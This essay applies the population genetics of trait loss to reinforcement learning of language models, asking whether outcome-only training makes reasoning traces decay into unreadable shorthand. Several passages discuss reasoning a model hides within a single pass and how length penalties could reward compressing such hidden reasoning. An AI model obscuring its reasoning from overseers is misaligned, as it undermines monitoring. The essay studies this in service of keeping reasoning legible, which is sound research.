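The last section used this same expression for deletions of spore genes. When 2Ns is far below 1, the factor is close to 1 and the outcome depends on drift. When 2Ns is well above 1, the factor is close to 2Ns and the outcome depends on selection. The changeover happens when the trait lowers fitness by roughly 1/(2N), which is 0.00005 for an effective population of 10,000, or one offspring in 20,000. The table applies the formula to the single gene with a mutation rate of one in a million.

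| Cost of the trait (N = 10,000) | Speed of loss relative to neutral | Half-life in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 1.05 | about 660,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1.58 | about 438,000 |
| 0.0005 | 10 | about 69,000 |

The threshold is gradual and depends on population size. A fitness disadvantage of 0.00005 would make almost no difference to how fast a trait is lost among 500 animals, but would speed up the loss a hundredfold among a million. Failing to find a disadvantage in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a trait is neutral.

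*Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) found that most studies that specifically looked for selection against an unused trait detected it. Some traits have harmful effects everywhere. Insecticide-resistant mosquitoes carry an altered enzyme that works less well in the nervous system, and where nobody sprays, they survive the winter less often and fall prey more often. Other harmful effects depend on the new environment. Sticklebacks that moved from the sea into lakes grow more slowly if they build armour plates, but only in fresh water.

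The disadvantage of keeping an unused trait can also shrink. In one New England population of potato beetles, a fitness disadvantage of insecticide resistance declined between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genes had changed to compensate. A trait that a species has had for a long time may therefore do little harm and disappear slowly.

Traits that reduce fitness may decay faster than neutral ones, but when Lahti and colleagues wrote, biologists had too few measurements of these fitness effects in wild populations to test this. The fastest trait losses often have more than one cause. For example, worms in a polluted cove lost most of their resistance to cadmium within 9 to 18 generations of a clean-up, but non-resistant worms were probably also arriving from outside the cove.

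### How long a silenced gene stays recoverable

A population that has stopped using a gene can sometimes start using it again if the gene has not collected too much damage. *The Gastric Phenotype in the Cypriniform Loaches* cites a 1994 estimate by Marshall, Raff and Raff that recovery of a lost form becomes highly improbable after about 10 million years.

How long an unused DNA sequence stays usable depends on its length, because a longer sequence is a larger target for mutations. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* (Forni, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which the chance of reviving a long protein-coding gene drops sharply after about one million years. Stretches of under 100 letters, such as the sites where proteins attach to switch genes on, can stay usable for tens of millions of years. A silenced trait may therefore lose its protein-coding genes long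 before it loses the sites that switched them on.

Some lineages have apparently regained traits after much longer gaps. One group of frogs regained teeth in the lower jaw after some 200 million years without them. This is consistent with the estimate, because the frogs had kept their upper teeth, so the genes for making teeth stayed in use. Birds, however, lost all their teeth. Researchers can induce chicken embryos to form tooth buds, probably because feathers and scales need some of the same early signals. The buds never form enamel or dentine, because birds used the genes for those tissues only in teeth, and those genes have decayed.

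### Shared genes

Lahti and colleagues call this kind of protection buttressing pleiotropy, in which a useless trait persists because it depends on the same genes as a useful one. They expected it to be especially common in behaviour, since animals use the same nerves and hormones for mating, feeding and avoiding predators. They acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated it directly in a natural population.

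The singing movements of a Hawaiian cricket may be an example of an unused trait that persists. Males attract females by rubbing their wings together, but the sound also attracts a fly whose larvae eat the crickets. On several islands, mutations have altered the wings so that they make no sound. Rayner and colleagues report that silent males still make the singing movements, with no reduction in effort after about 50 generations, even though this uses energy. The nerve circuits that drive the wings are closely tied to other behaviours, so a mutation that stopped the movement would probably harm those behaviours too.

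The explanation is plausible, but 50 generations may not have been enough time for the crickets to lose the behavior. In a population of 10,000, a new variant with a 1% advantage would need more than a thousand generations to spread from a single copy.

Biologists can test whether a trait has a hidden use by looking at its genes. Dodder, a parasitic plant, takes its sugar from other plants and seems to have little need for photosynthesis. But selection still removes harmful changes from its photosynthesis genes, so the plant must be using them for something. The genes for a trait with no remaining use should instead accumulate changes at the neutral rate, as the broken enamel gene does.

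### Low cost and shielding from expression

Many behaviours use little energy because animals perform them only when something triggers them. California ground squirrels, for example, throw sand at rattlesnakes. Near Lake Tahoe, where there have been no dangerous snakes for an estimated 70,000 years, the squirrels still recognise and harass snakes, though they have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom. A squirrel that never meets a snake spends no energy fighting one, but its body probably has to maintain venom resistance all the time. Low energy use delays the loss of a trait but doesn't prevent it. Arctic ground squirrels have lived without snakes for about three million years and no longer treat rattlesnakes as dangerous.

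Selection can act on a behaviour only through what the animal does. Rayner and colleagues argue that the early loss of a physical trait can therefore protect the behaviour that went with it. African village weavers throw out cuckoo eggs, which they recognise because their own eggs have distinctive colours. After people took the birds to islands without cuckoos, the egg colours became less distinctive and the weavers got worse at picking out foreign eggs, though they could still recognise an egg that looked different enough from their own. As the colours faded, the birds had fewer chances to use this ability, whether it would have helped or harmed them, so selection had less effect on it.

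*The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV* models flexible traits and reports a similar result. When the environment becomes constant, selection removes flexibility only if it lowers fitness, and even then the removal probably takes hundreds of generations.

However, a behaviour that animals perform only on cue can evidently disappear within a few years. Many water fleas swim away from light when they smell fish. Researchers hatched dormant eggs from lake sediment and found this response in six of ten clones from a period with many fish, but in only one of ten from a decade after the fish had declined. The samples are small, and sensing fish may have reduced the fleas' fitness. Rayner and colleagues also note that nobody has tested quantitatively whether behaviours outlast physical traits. Biologists may have paid more attention to surprising cases of persistence.

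### Occasional use

A trait that looks useless may still be needed very rarely. *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007) calculates how rare that need can be for the trait to persist. In its model, individuals can switch between two forms, but mutations destroy the switch at rate m. Occasionally the environment changes and kills every individual without a working switch.

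In a constant environment, the expected time until the switch is lost depends mainly on 1/(m + s/2), where s is the advantage of losing it. If s is zero, this is 1/m, or a million generations at the mutation rate used above. Population size has little effect because it enters the formula only as a logarithm.

Each change in the environment resets the time to loss. In a single large population, the switch survives for at least 100 million generations on average if the time to loss is more than 18 times the usual gap between changes. With a time to loss of a million generations, one change every 55,000 generations is enough. If the species consists of several connected populations, the ratio only has to exceed 1.3, so one change every 770,000 generations is enough. The model makes it easier for a rarely used switch to persist, because it assumes that each change kills every individual that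 has lost the switch.

Visser, Alborn and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, simulated a milder case. Each of 10,000 individuals had a small genetic network that controlled whether it made fat or absorbed it from food, and a wrong choice only reduced its number of offspring. The mutation rate was one in a thousand per gene, far higher than in the examples above. In populations that never needed the network again, its choices ended up no better than chance. In populations that needed it about once every 100 generations, its accuracy fell at first and then recovered to more than 90%, compared with more than 75% when they needed it once every 1,000 generations. Accuracy recovered because selection favored networks that mutations were less likely to disrupt.

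### When the environment supplies the function

A species can lose a trait because another species provides the same function. Ellers, Kiers and colleagues (2012) call this compensated trait loss in *Ecological interactions drive evolutionary loss of traits*. The first species still needs the function, but the loss can go unnoticed for as long as the other species provides it.

Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but the ancestors of humans and other primates ate so much fruit that mutations could break the last gene in the pathway without doing harm. The loss became obvious only when sailors went months without fresh food and developed scurvy. The earlier genes still work because the body needs them for other purposes.

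Other organisms have lost far more. Some parasitic plants no longer photosynthesise, and one lineage lost at least 30 chloroplast genes in about five million years. Some ants that live on acacia trees lack an active enzyme for digesting ordinary sugar. The tree's nectar contains that sugar in already digested form. Related ants that feed more widely still have the enzyme. Ants without it are poorly equipped to feed anywhere else, which ties them to the tree.

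One of the best-supported cases in the survey by Ellers and colleagues was at least partly wrong. Parasitic wasps grow up inside other insects and eat their fat. Most species tested did not gain fat as adults, even on a sugary diet, so biologists concluded that more than 200 million years ago their common ancestor had lost the ability to make fat. A few species could make fat and had apparently regained the ability.

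Bertanne Visser, who had worked on the original studies, later tested this with her colleagues in the wasp *Leptopilina heterotoma*. They raised daughters of the same mother on either a lean or a fat species of fruit fly, then fed them honey mixed with water containing heavy hydrogen. This hydrogen turns up in a wasp's fat only if she is making new fat. Wasps from lean hosts generally made fat, and their sisters from fat hosts did not. The species had kept the ability but switched it off when food was rich. Earlier experiments had missed this because they tested each species on only one kind of host.

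Two genes essential for making fat also appear intact in four other parasitic insects that were thought to have lost this ability. Forni and colleagues add that a later study found several more wasp species that turn sugar into fat, though most of the group hasn't been properly tested. A trait that an organism doesn't express under one set of conditions may still appear under another.

### A song that became more elaborate

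A trait can become more complex under relaxed selection. The Bengalese finch is a domesticated form of the white-rumped munia, a wild Asian songbird that people brought to Japan about 250 years ago. According to *The domestication of the larynx*, breeders selected the birds for fertility in captivity, not for their song. Yet the finches sing more complicated songs than their wild relatives, and their songs vary more from bird to bird. Of the cases here, this one is closest to a written reasoning trace, because song is a learned signal that works only if a listener can make sense of it.

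The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributed the change to relaxed selection. If selection had kept the song simple and uniform in the wild, variants that would have failed there could survive in a cage, where young birds would learn them. The same process that degrades an unused eye could then enrich a song, because a random change to a short, fixed song is likely to add variety.

*Self domestication and the evolution of language* describes a study by Kagawa and colleagues that suggests the need to recognize their own species originally kept munias' songs simple and uniform. Munias that mistake another species for their own can waste a breeding season on infertile hybrids, and a simple, uniform song makes the mistake less likely. In three wild populations on Taiwan, the songs were more complex where fewer closely related species lived nearby. A cage with no other species would be the extreme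 case. Three populations are very few for a correlation, but domestication cannot explain the differences between wild birds. If this account is right, the domesticated finch's song became richer but less useful for identifying the singer's species, which was one of its main functions.

A competing explanation is lower stress. Suzuki and colleagues found lower levels of the stress hormone corticosterone in Bengalese finches than in munias, including munias raised in captivity. The hormone affects the development of the brain regions that control song, so calmer birds might develop more elaborate songs whether or not selection had favoured simple ones. *To Tame a Songbird* points out that domestication usually weakens the selection pressures of the wild and adds selection for living close to others, which could have favoured calm birds. In that case, the song would have changed as a side effect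 of selection for tameness. Both explanations could be partly right, since lower stress might produce new song variants and the absence of other species might allow them to persist.

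## Which parts of the theory carry over to training a language model?

Selection carries over almost exactly to outcome-only reinforcement, and genetic drift carries over in a weaker form, but mutation has no close counterpart. This is a problem for the relaxed-selection hypothesis, because in its strict form a trait decays through steady random damage, and training may not cause any.

### The covariance rule

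Suppose that a model can write several different traces for a problem, and writes trace i with probability pᵢ. Each trace leads to an answer and so has an advantage Aᵢ. An idealised training step multiplies each probability by exp(ηAᵢ), where η is the step size, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ × exp(ηAᵢ) ÷ (sum of pⱼ × exp(ηAⱼ) over all traces)

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this update as the best trade-off between raising the average advantage and staying close to the current model.

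Now give every trace a number z for some feature of its text, such as 1 for plain English and 0 for garbled. When the step size is small, exp(ηA) is close to 1 + ηA, and the update becomes

new pᵢ ≈ pᵢ × [1 + η(Aᵢ − average A)]

Multiplying both sides by zᵢ and adding up over all the traces gives

change in average z ≈ η × Cov(z, A)

The covariance, Cov(z, A), is the average of z × A minus the average of z times the average of A. If a trace either has the feature or lacks it, this works out as

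Cov(z, A) = share with the feature × share without it × difference in average advantage

A feature therefore spreads when the traces that have it score better on average, whatever the reason. For a given difference in score, it spreads fastest when about half of the traces have it.

This is the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price set out in papers of 1970 and 1972. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the whole equation as

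change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here w is relative fitness, the factor by which a type becomes more or less common in one round, and E is the average over all types. The second term covers changes within the types themselves, such as mutations that make offspring differ from their parents. If each distinct text counts as a type, this term is zero, because a training step doesn't change how readable a given text is.

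Frank uses this equation to derive a single law that has natural selection, Bayesian updating and gradient descent as special cases. But he stresses that the equation is a form of bookkeeping. It holds for any change, so the fact that training fits it is not evidence that training resembles evolution. The substantive claim is that a trace's fitness depends only on its advantage, and experiments can test its predictions.

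Rad and colleagues ran one such test, with correctness as the feature. They trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs and made the checker accept some wrong programs and reject some right ones, at rates they controlled. Under the rule, accuracy should rise if the checker accepts right programs at a higher rate than wrong ones, and fall if it accepts them at a lower rate. The results matched both predictions. Readability should likewise rise if plain traces earn more reward on average than garbled ones, and fall if they earn less, even if the difference arises by accident.

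### A worked example with eight traces

Under the rule, training can favor or disfavor readable traces even when the reward ignores readability. Readability is neutral only if plain and garbled traces happen to earn the same reward on average.

The example in the table has eight equally likely traces for one problem, four plain (z = 1) and four garbled (z = 0). It uses the reward itself in place of the advantage. Subtracting the group's average reward would not change the covariance, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.5 here, would roughly double every figure.

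| Case | Average reward, plain | Average reward, garbled | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plain and one garbled trace are right | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.125 |
| Two plain and two garbled traces are right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two and two are right, and each plain trace loses 0.1 for length | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.025 |

In the first case, one step of size 0.1 raises the share of plain traces from 50% to about 51.25%, although nobody rewarded plainness. Selection still maintains the trait because plain traces lead to right answers more often. The second case is relaxed selection in the strict sense. The third is reversed selection, because plain traces are longer in this example and the length penalty works against them, even though it does not target readability.

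All three rewards ignore how readable the trace is. The reward rule alone cannot determine which case a real run resembles. That depends on how much plain writing helps or hinders the model, and on how much readability varies between attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts are equally readable, readability cannot affect their relative scores.

### How batch size limits drift

These covariances describe the whole range of traces that a model might write, but a training step uses only a sample. In the second case, z and the reward each differ from their average by 0.5, up or down. The product of the two differences is therefore +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. The average of n such products typically misses zero by about

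0.25 ÷ √n

The noise is 0.088 for a batch of 8 traces and 0.008 for a batch of 1,024. The length penalty's covariance of −0.025 is less than a third the size of the noise in the smaller batch, but about three times the size of the noise in the larger one. Weak selection can therefore outweigh drift in large batches, as it can in large biological populations.

Rad and colleagues show that this sampling noise has the same mathematical form as drift in the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of chance in population genetics. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) derive the same form in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*. In both accounts, the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Rad and colleagues add that it is proportional to the step size, so a smaller step reduces noise in training much as a larger population reduces drift in evolution.

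The difference between drift and selection becomes very large over many steps, because a systematic push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while noise grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps with 1,024 traces each, and half of the traces start out plain.

| Step size | Typical change from drift alone | Share of plain traces after 1,000 steps with the 0.1 penalty |
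|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 percentage points, up or down | below 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.25 percentage points, up or down | 27% |

The step sizes are arbitrary, and the calculation treats all problems as one pool. Even so, the calculation makes drift alone an unlikely explanation for any large change in readability during a run of this size.

Drift also doesn't favor garbled text. If one trace in 1,000 starts out garbled and garbling doesn't affect the reward, random sampling leaves that share unchanged on average. The probability that garbled text eventually takes over is therefore one in 1,000, equal to its starting share, as it would be for a neutral gene variant. In cave animals, mutation keeps producing broken copies of unused genes, so one eventually takes over. For reasoning traces to decay the same way, training would need a similar one-way source of damage.

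### Where the rule is only approximate

With very small steps, the idealised update becomes the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to describe how strategies spread through a population. An option's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far the option's reward exceeds the average. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives the equation as a limiting form of PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on.

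Ordinary training does not quite follow the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) examines the policy gradient, the basic method of raising the probability of successful choices. Language models turn their internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which multiplies the update by an extra factor, the option's own probability. A rare option therefore gains probability very slowly, however good it is. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds the same discrepancy and notes that the natural gradient, a variant that measures distance by changes in probability, restores the replicator equation.

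Rad and colleagues calculate that the extra factor makes plain GRPO favour whichever correct approach is already most common. If two approaches account for 90% and 10% of a model's correct attempts, the first grows at the expense of the second even though both earn the full reward. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, by contrast, GRPO preserves the ratio between equally correct traces, which then drifts with the noise in each batch. The two papers disagree because Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the replicator form of the update, while Rad and colleagues use the version with the extra factor.

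A head start can also grow through sampling alone. Traces that the model happens to sample more often get more reinforcement, so they appear more often in the next batch. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares training to a Pólya urn, in which a person draws a coloured ball and returns it with another of the same colour, so early luck affects all later draws.

Either effect mostly favors the style of reasoning that is already common. After fine-tuning, a model usually has a strong habit of writing in ordinary language, and garbled traces are rare at first. But if some shorthand became the usual style of correct attempts, the same effects would entrench it.

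Shared weights are a bigger complication. In the idealised rule, a trace's probability depends on its own advantage compared with the average. In a network, according to *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), the log-probability of trace i changes at the rate

η × (sum over sampled traces j of Aⱼ × overlap between i and j)

where the overlap measures how far a weight change that favours trace j also favours trace i. A trace can become more likely because similar traces did well, even if the model never wrote it during training. A habit that paid off in programming could spread to chemistry. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the push away from wrong attempts can lower the probability of every sampled trace, including the right ones.

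This is the training equivalent of pleiotropy. By the formula, pressure to write clear answers keeps traces readable only to the extent that the overlap between the two is large and positive. If the network has learned to treat the trace and the answer as separate kinds of writing, the overlap may be small.

Despite these complications, the covariance rule predicts a fall in entropy that researchers observe. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If z is the log-probability of a choice, the rule implies that entropy falls when likely choices also have high advantages. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes theoretical work that identified tokens with a strong covariance of this kind as the main cause of entropy collapse, in which the model becomes nearly deterministic. Two published remedies,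 Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, limit the updates on those tokens.

### Hitchhiking

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) explains that in GRPO all the tokens of an attempt share one advantage. A whole attempt therefore behaves like a single chromosome, and useless text can hitchhike, meaning that it is reinforced because it appears alongside useful text. But the model writes new attempts at every step, which separates features much as the reshuffling of DNA between generations separates neighbouring genes. A useless feature therefore keeps spreading only if the model regularly writes it in the same attempts as something useful.

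The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that training reinforces patterns in reasoning traces that correlated with reward, whether or not they helped to produce it. Its main example is a model that decides loan applications and earns reward under a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians.

Early on, the model approves some Canadians by chance, after traces that discuss income or education. Training reinforces those traces whole, including the parts that had no bearing on the reward. Meanwhile, the model learns the rule. It can apply the rule explicitly, by writing down the applicant's nationality, or silently, within a single pass through the network. While the silent method is unreliable, traces that mention nationality get more reward, so the covariance between mentioning it and reward is positive and the habit spreads. Once the silent method works just as well, mentioning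 nationality no longer affects the reward. The covariance falls to zero and the habit stops spreading, however common it is by then. The post describes this as a race between explicit and implicit reasoning, and reports that the trained model still mostly followed the rule when it had to answer without a trace.

Another post, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, starts from the principle that training should favour patterns of thought when they cause behaviour that gets them selected. This principle doesn't cover vestigial reasoning, which persists without causing anything.

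The account is most convincing for easy tasks. A loan decision takes one internal step, but a long proof does not fit into a single pass, so some of the written steps must contribute to the answer. In the comments on the post, its author suggests that vestigial text could still appear in such cases, for example if a model worked out five steps at once internally but still wrote each one down. A length penalty would probably remove much of this text, but the author advises against one because it would also reward the model for fitting hidden reasoning into fewer words.

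Hitchhiking and inertia can preserve vestigial text of this kind as ordinary, readable prose, so a trace can become less important in causing the answer while staying just as legible. The silent Hawaiian crickets are a fair comparison, since they still make the movements of singing but produce no sound.

*A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, an openly speculative post, proposes that garbled words hitchhike too. The reward depends only on the output, but the update changes the whole sequence, so it can also reinforce odd words in the trace. This is compatible with the covariance rule. The post also suggests that strange words multiply late in training because average rewards are higher by then, so each odd word gets a stronger boost. That explanation fails for GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, so the advantages of right attempts shrink as success becomes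 routine. For strange words to multiply through selection, they must appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, or overlap with other text that does.

### Variation, pull-back and time

| Biology | Training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in a population | Traces that a model might write for a problem | One set of weights produces all the traces |
| Relative fitness | exp(ηA), rescaled | Developers decide what earns reward |
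| Genetic drift | Sampling noise | Smaller steps reduce it, as well as larger batches |
| Immigrants from the surface | KL penalty | The pull strengthens as traces diverge |
| Mutation | Unusual traces that the model samples | They come from a model of human text |

The last row matters most for the hypothesis. Mutations occur regardless of whether the result works, whereas a language model's unusual traces still come from training on human writing, and most of them are different ways of writing sensibly.

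Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, found that outcome-only training mainly selected among reasoning patterns the model already had. They gave models number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems before and after training, and sorted the traces by pattern, such as how many lines a calculation took or whether the model checked its work after each step. They measured each pattern's success rate by giving a model part of a trace in that pattern and letting it finish. After training, the models used the more successful patterns far more often, while the success rate within a pattern sometimes barely changed, most clearly in the number puzzles. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) likewise observes that reasoning patterns typically do not emerge from scratch, and traces them to human-designed prompts and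 human preferences.

A private shorthand would have to turn up by chance in successful traces before training could spread it, and even then it would spread slowly at first. If one trace in 1,000 is garbled, and garbled traces receive 0.1 more reward than plain ones, the covariance between garbling and reward is 0.0001. At a step size of 0.1, garbled traces would need about 690 steps to make up half of all traces, and the extra factor in the ordinary policy gradient would delay them further. This offers less protection against shorthand that develops in small stages, such as dropping an article or shortening a word, because both are common in human notes and each stage only has to differ slightly from the one before.

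Weights also change mainly in response to reward, whereas DNA copying errors continue at the same rate whether or not a species is still adapting. In outcome-only training, the reward signal disappears once attempts all succeed or all fail, so any decay that the reward drives should stop when learning stops. Without that signal, training also can't repair earlier decay. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a run with a 7-billion-parameter model in which accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. The model's outputs had begun to reach the length limit before giving an answer. Most updates around that time had no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stayed near zero.

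The KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward a reference model, is partly analogous to the river fish that keep carrying working eye genes into caves. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar include it in a trace's fitness by subtracting β × ln(p ÷ p_ref), where β is the penalty's weight and p and p_ref are the trace's probabilities in the trained and reference models. At equilibrium, a reward advantage of c multiplies a type of trace's odds in the reference model by exp(c/β). With the weight of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of garbled text by about 12. If one in 1,000 traces were garbled in the reference model, the rate would rise to about 12 in 1,000 and then stop. An advantage of 0.4 would multiply the odds by about 22,000, and 96% of traces would be garbled. The penalty can therefore keep garbled traces rare if their reward advantage is small, but not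 if it is large. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats a whole trace as a single choice, while GRPO applies the penalty token by token.

Training runs are also short by the standards of biology. An unused gene with a typical mutation rate has a half-life of several hundred thousand generations, while the failed run above lasted a few thousand steps. A step is not equivalent to a generation, since one update can change billions of weights, and the style of traces can shift quickly. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports experiments in which early traces contained varied, human-sounding words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by steps 80 to 200 had settled into rigid templates built on words such as "so" and "let". A change that fast is hard to attribute to drift. The traces also became more uniform, and the new words are no harder to read.

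### Does undirected change favour garbling?

Frank's law splits each training update into a force that improves performance, a bias from other sources (such as the optimiser's momentum or a pull towards earlier weights), and noise that averages zero. Only the bias could make neglected reasoning traces decay steadily, as unused genes do, and to do so it would have to push towards garbled text.

The best evidence comes from training with random rewards. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which advantages are equally likely to be positive or negative and are unrelated to the text. The main part of the update then has no effect on entropy on average. The remaining effect comes from clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its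 earlier value.

The upper and lower limits in clipping have opposite effects on entropy. The upper limit cuts short increases in a token's probability. Rare tokens tend to reach it first, so it holds them back and lowers entropy. The lower limit cuts short decreases in a token's probability, which protects rare tokens and raises entropy. Park and colleagues show that these effects depend on pretrained language models putting most of their probability on a few tokens.

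In their experiments with random rewards, entropy fell overall across a broad range of model families. Undirected updates therefore pushed the models towards the words that were already most likely. In a model trained on human text, those are mostly ordinary words in ordinary places, so this bias works against garbling. Developers can adjust this bias. They often raise the upper limit to keep a model exploring, which weakens the pressure against rare tokens, and tightening the lower limit protects them. Two runs with the same reward could then differ in how readily odd words survive.

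Entropy is an imperfect measure of readability, because a model that repeats one phrase forever has very low entropy but makes no sense. The analysis also keeps only the effects proportional to the step size, and random changes could still do damage through smaller effects that grow with its square. Pretraining leaves the weights near a setting that predicts human text well, and a random move away from it will usually make the predictions slightly worse. These small declines could add up over many steps, which would be the closest thing in training to mutation accumulation.

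Most random damage of that kind would also harm the answers, so the reward would work against it. Only changes that spoil the trace but leave the answer intact could build up unopposed. Koller's proof that outcome-only reinforcement permits unbounded language drift implies that the reward alone need not prevent such changes, but it does not show that training produces them. If readable text even slightly raises or lowers the reward, the covariance rule suggests that selection would outweigh this slow damage in any run with large batches.

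## Does readable text help a model reach the right answer?

Outcome-only training can preserve readable traces, work against them or leave them to chance, depending on how much readable text helps the model. A model might benefit from writing down its steps without benefiting from writing them in language that people can follow. There is much stronger evidence that written steps help than that readable wording does.

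### Why reinforcement learning lengthens traces

A hard problem often needs intermediate results, and a model that has written one down can read it back and build on it. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each problem is a list of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the model has to give their product. Some training examples give the answer immediately, while others include the running product after each number, so that each step takes only one multiplication. In the main experiment, a quarter of the examples included the running product.

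After pretraining on millions of these examples, small transformers had learned the long method and used it about a quarter of the time. Their short answers were no better than chance, so accuracy over random samples was about 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they gave short answers and were right half the time.

The models tended to give short answers because long examples were too rare. A long solution begins by repeating the first number in the list, and a short answer matches that number half the time. After writing that number, the model can stop or continue. If p is the share of long examples, the model is more likely to continue only when p > (1 − p) ÷ 2, that is, when p exceeds one third. The threshold in the experiments was about the same.

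Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, including GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone. A long solution is twice as likely to be right as a short one, so if the model trains only on its successes, the odds of a long solution double in each round. The share of long solutions rises from 25% to 40% in the first round, which is enough to pass the threshold, and then to 57% and 73%. Even if only one solution in 1,000 were long at first, the share would pass the threshold after nine rounds. In the GRPO experiments, accuracy climbed quickly from chance to 100%, and the typical response grew from one number to 50.

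This follows from the covariance rule, since long solutions have a covariance with reward of 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.094, even though the reward does not depend on length. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in small models learning multiplication and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a mix of short and long solutions to school and competition mathematics. The explanation assumes the pretraining data already contain some correct long solutions. When reinforcement learning began too early in pretraining, responses could grow longer without the model learning the task.

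The result supports readable traces only indirectly. Reinforcement learning amplified a way of writing that the model had learned in pretraining, but any other notation that recorded the running products as reliably would have earned the same reward. Most worked solutions in a language model's pretraining data are human explanations, so such a model starts out much more likely to use ordinary language and standard notation.

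### Which parts of a trace do the work

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured how much each part of a trace contributes. They cut a trace at some point, let the model finish it 128 times, and called the share of correct answers the trace's potential at that point. If the potential jumps from 20% to 70% over a few lines, those lines probably got the model past something that is usually hard for it.

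Some of these jumps occur where a mathematician would expect them. To take the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1, for instance, it helps to notice that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is the square of n² + 3n + 1. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 36% to 62% of successful traces had a sharp rise of this kind, depending on the model.

Much of the remaining text contributed less. Only 15% to 45% of successful traces made steady progress. Some included long detours that lowered the chance of success. In others, the potential stayed near zero until the very end, when the model guessed correctly. This happened in 20% of successful traces from the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and in none from Qwen3-32B.

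Bachmann and colleagues point out that a stretch of reasoning may be useful even if potential stays flat across it. A model may be able to do a long multiplication reliably but still have to write it out. Potential identifies the steps where a model often fails, but it can miss routine work that the answer also depends on.

They also gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's trace. As little as 20% of the trace markedly improved the weaker model's performance on problems it had previously failed. This worked even between model families, such as from GPT-OSS-20B to the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The weaker model could not have used the trace if its useful content had been in a code private to the stronger model, so this is some of the best evidence that the useful content is in shared language. Two models trained on similar text could still share habits that a person would find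 obscure.

A person can follow every sentence of a model's successful reasoning and still not know which steps the model needed. Bachmann and colleagues found large rises in potential at calculations that looked trivial. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the text alone reveals the important steps reasonably well in wrong responses, but hardly at all in right ones.

One direct way to test whether plain wording helps a model is to reward the model for unreadable reasoning. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports that trying this on a small model failed to produce reasoning that was both unreadable and useful, although a larger model might behave differently.

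### What length penalties remove

The main argument that readable text is a burden is that it is long. A model trained with a length penalty might therefore replace ordinary sentences with a denser private language.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes a typical penalty. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts, and the reward for each one is

reward = accuracy × [1 − α × σ(z)]

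Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variable z is how much longer the attempt is than the average right attempt, in standard deviations, and σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1. With α at 0.4, a right answer of average length earns 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. Any right answer earns at least 0.6, so the model can't increase its reward on a problem by giving a shorter but wrong answer.

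The experiment applied this penalty to the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. Its traces became shorter and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up, but it began to take shortcuts on other tasks. Given a 2,500-token text with one misspelled word, the original model found the correct number of errors 94% of the time by checking word by word. After training, it succeeded 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. Asking it to work step by step brought back the word-by-word checking, so the model had kept the ability but used it less. With 100 attempts per model, the ten-point drop is suggestive but not conclusive.

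Anwar and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with their own length penalty, which applied only when all eight attempts at a problem were right. After 200 steps, the median trace of GPT-OSS-120B had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230, and its accuracy had fallen on all three tests.

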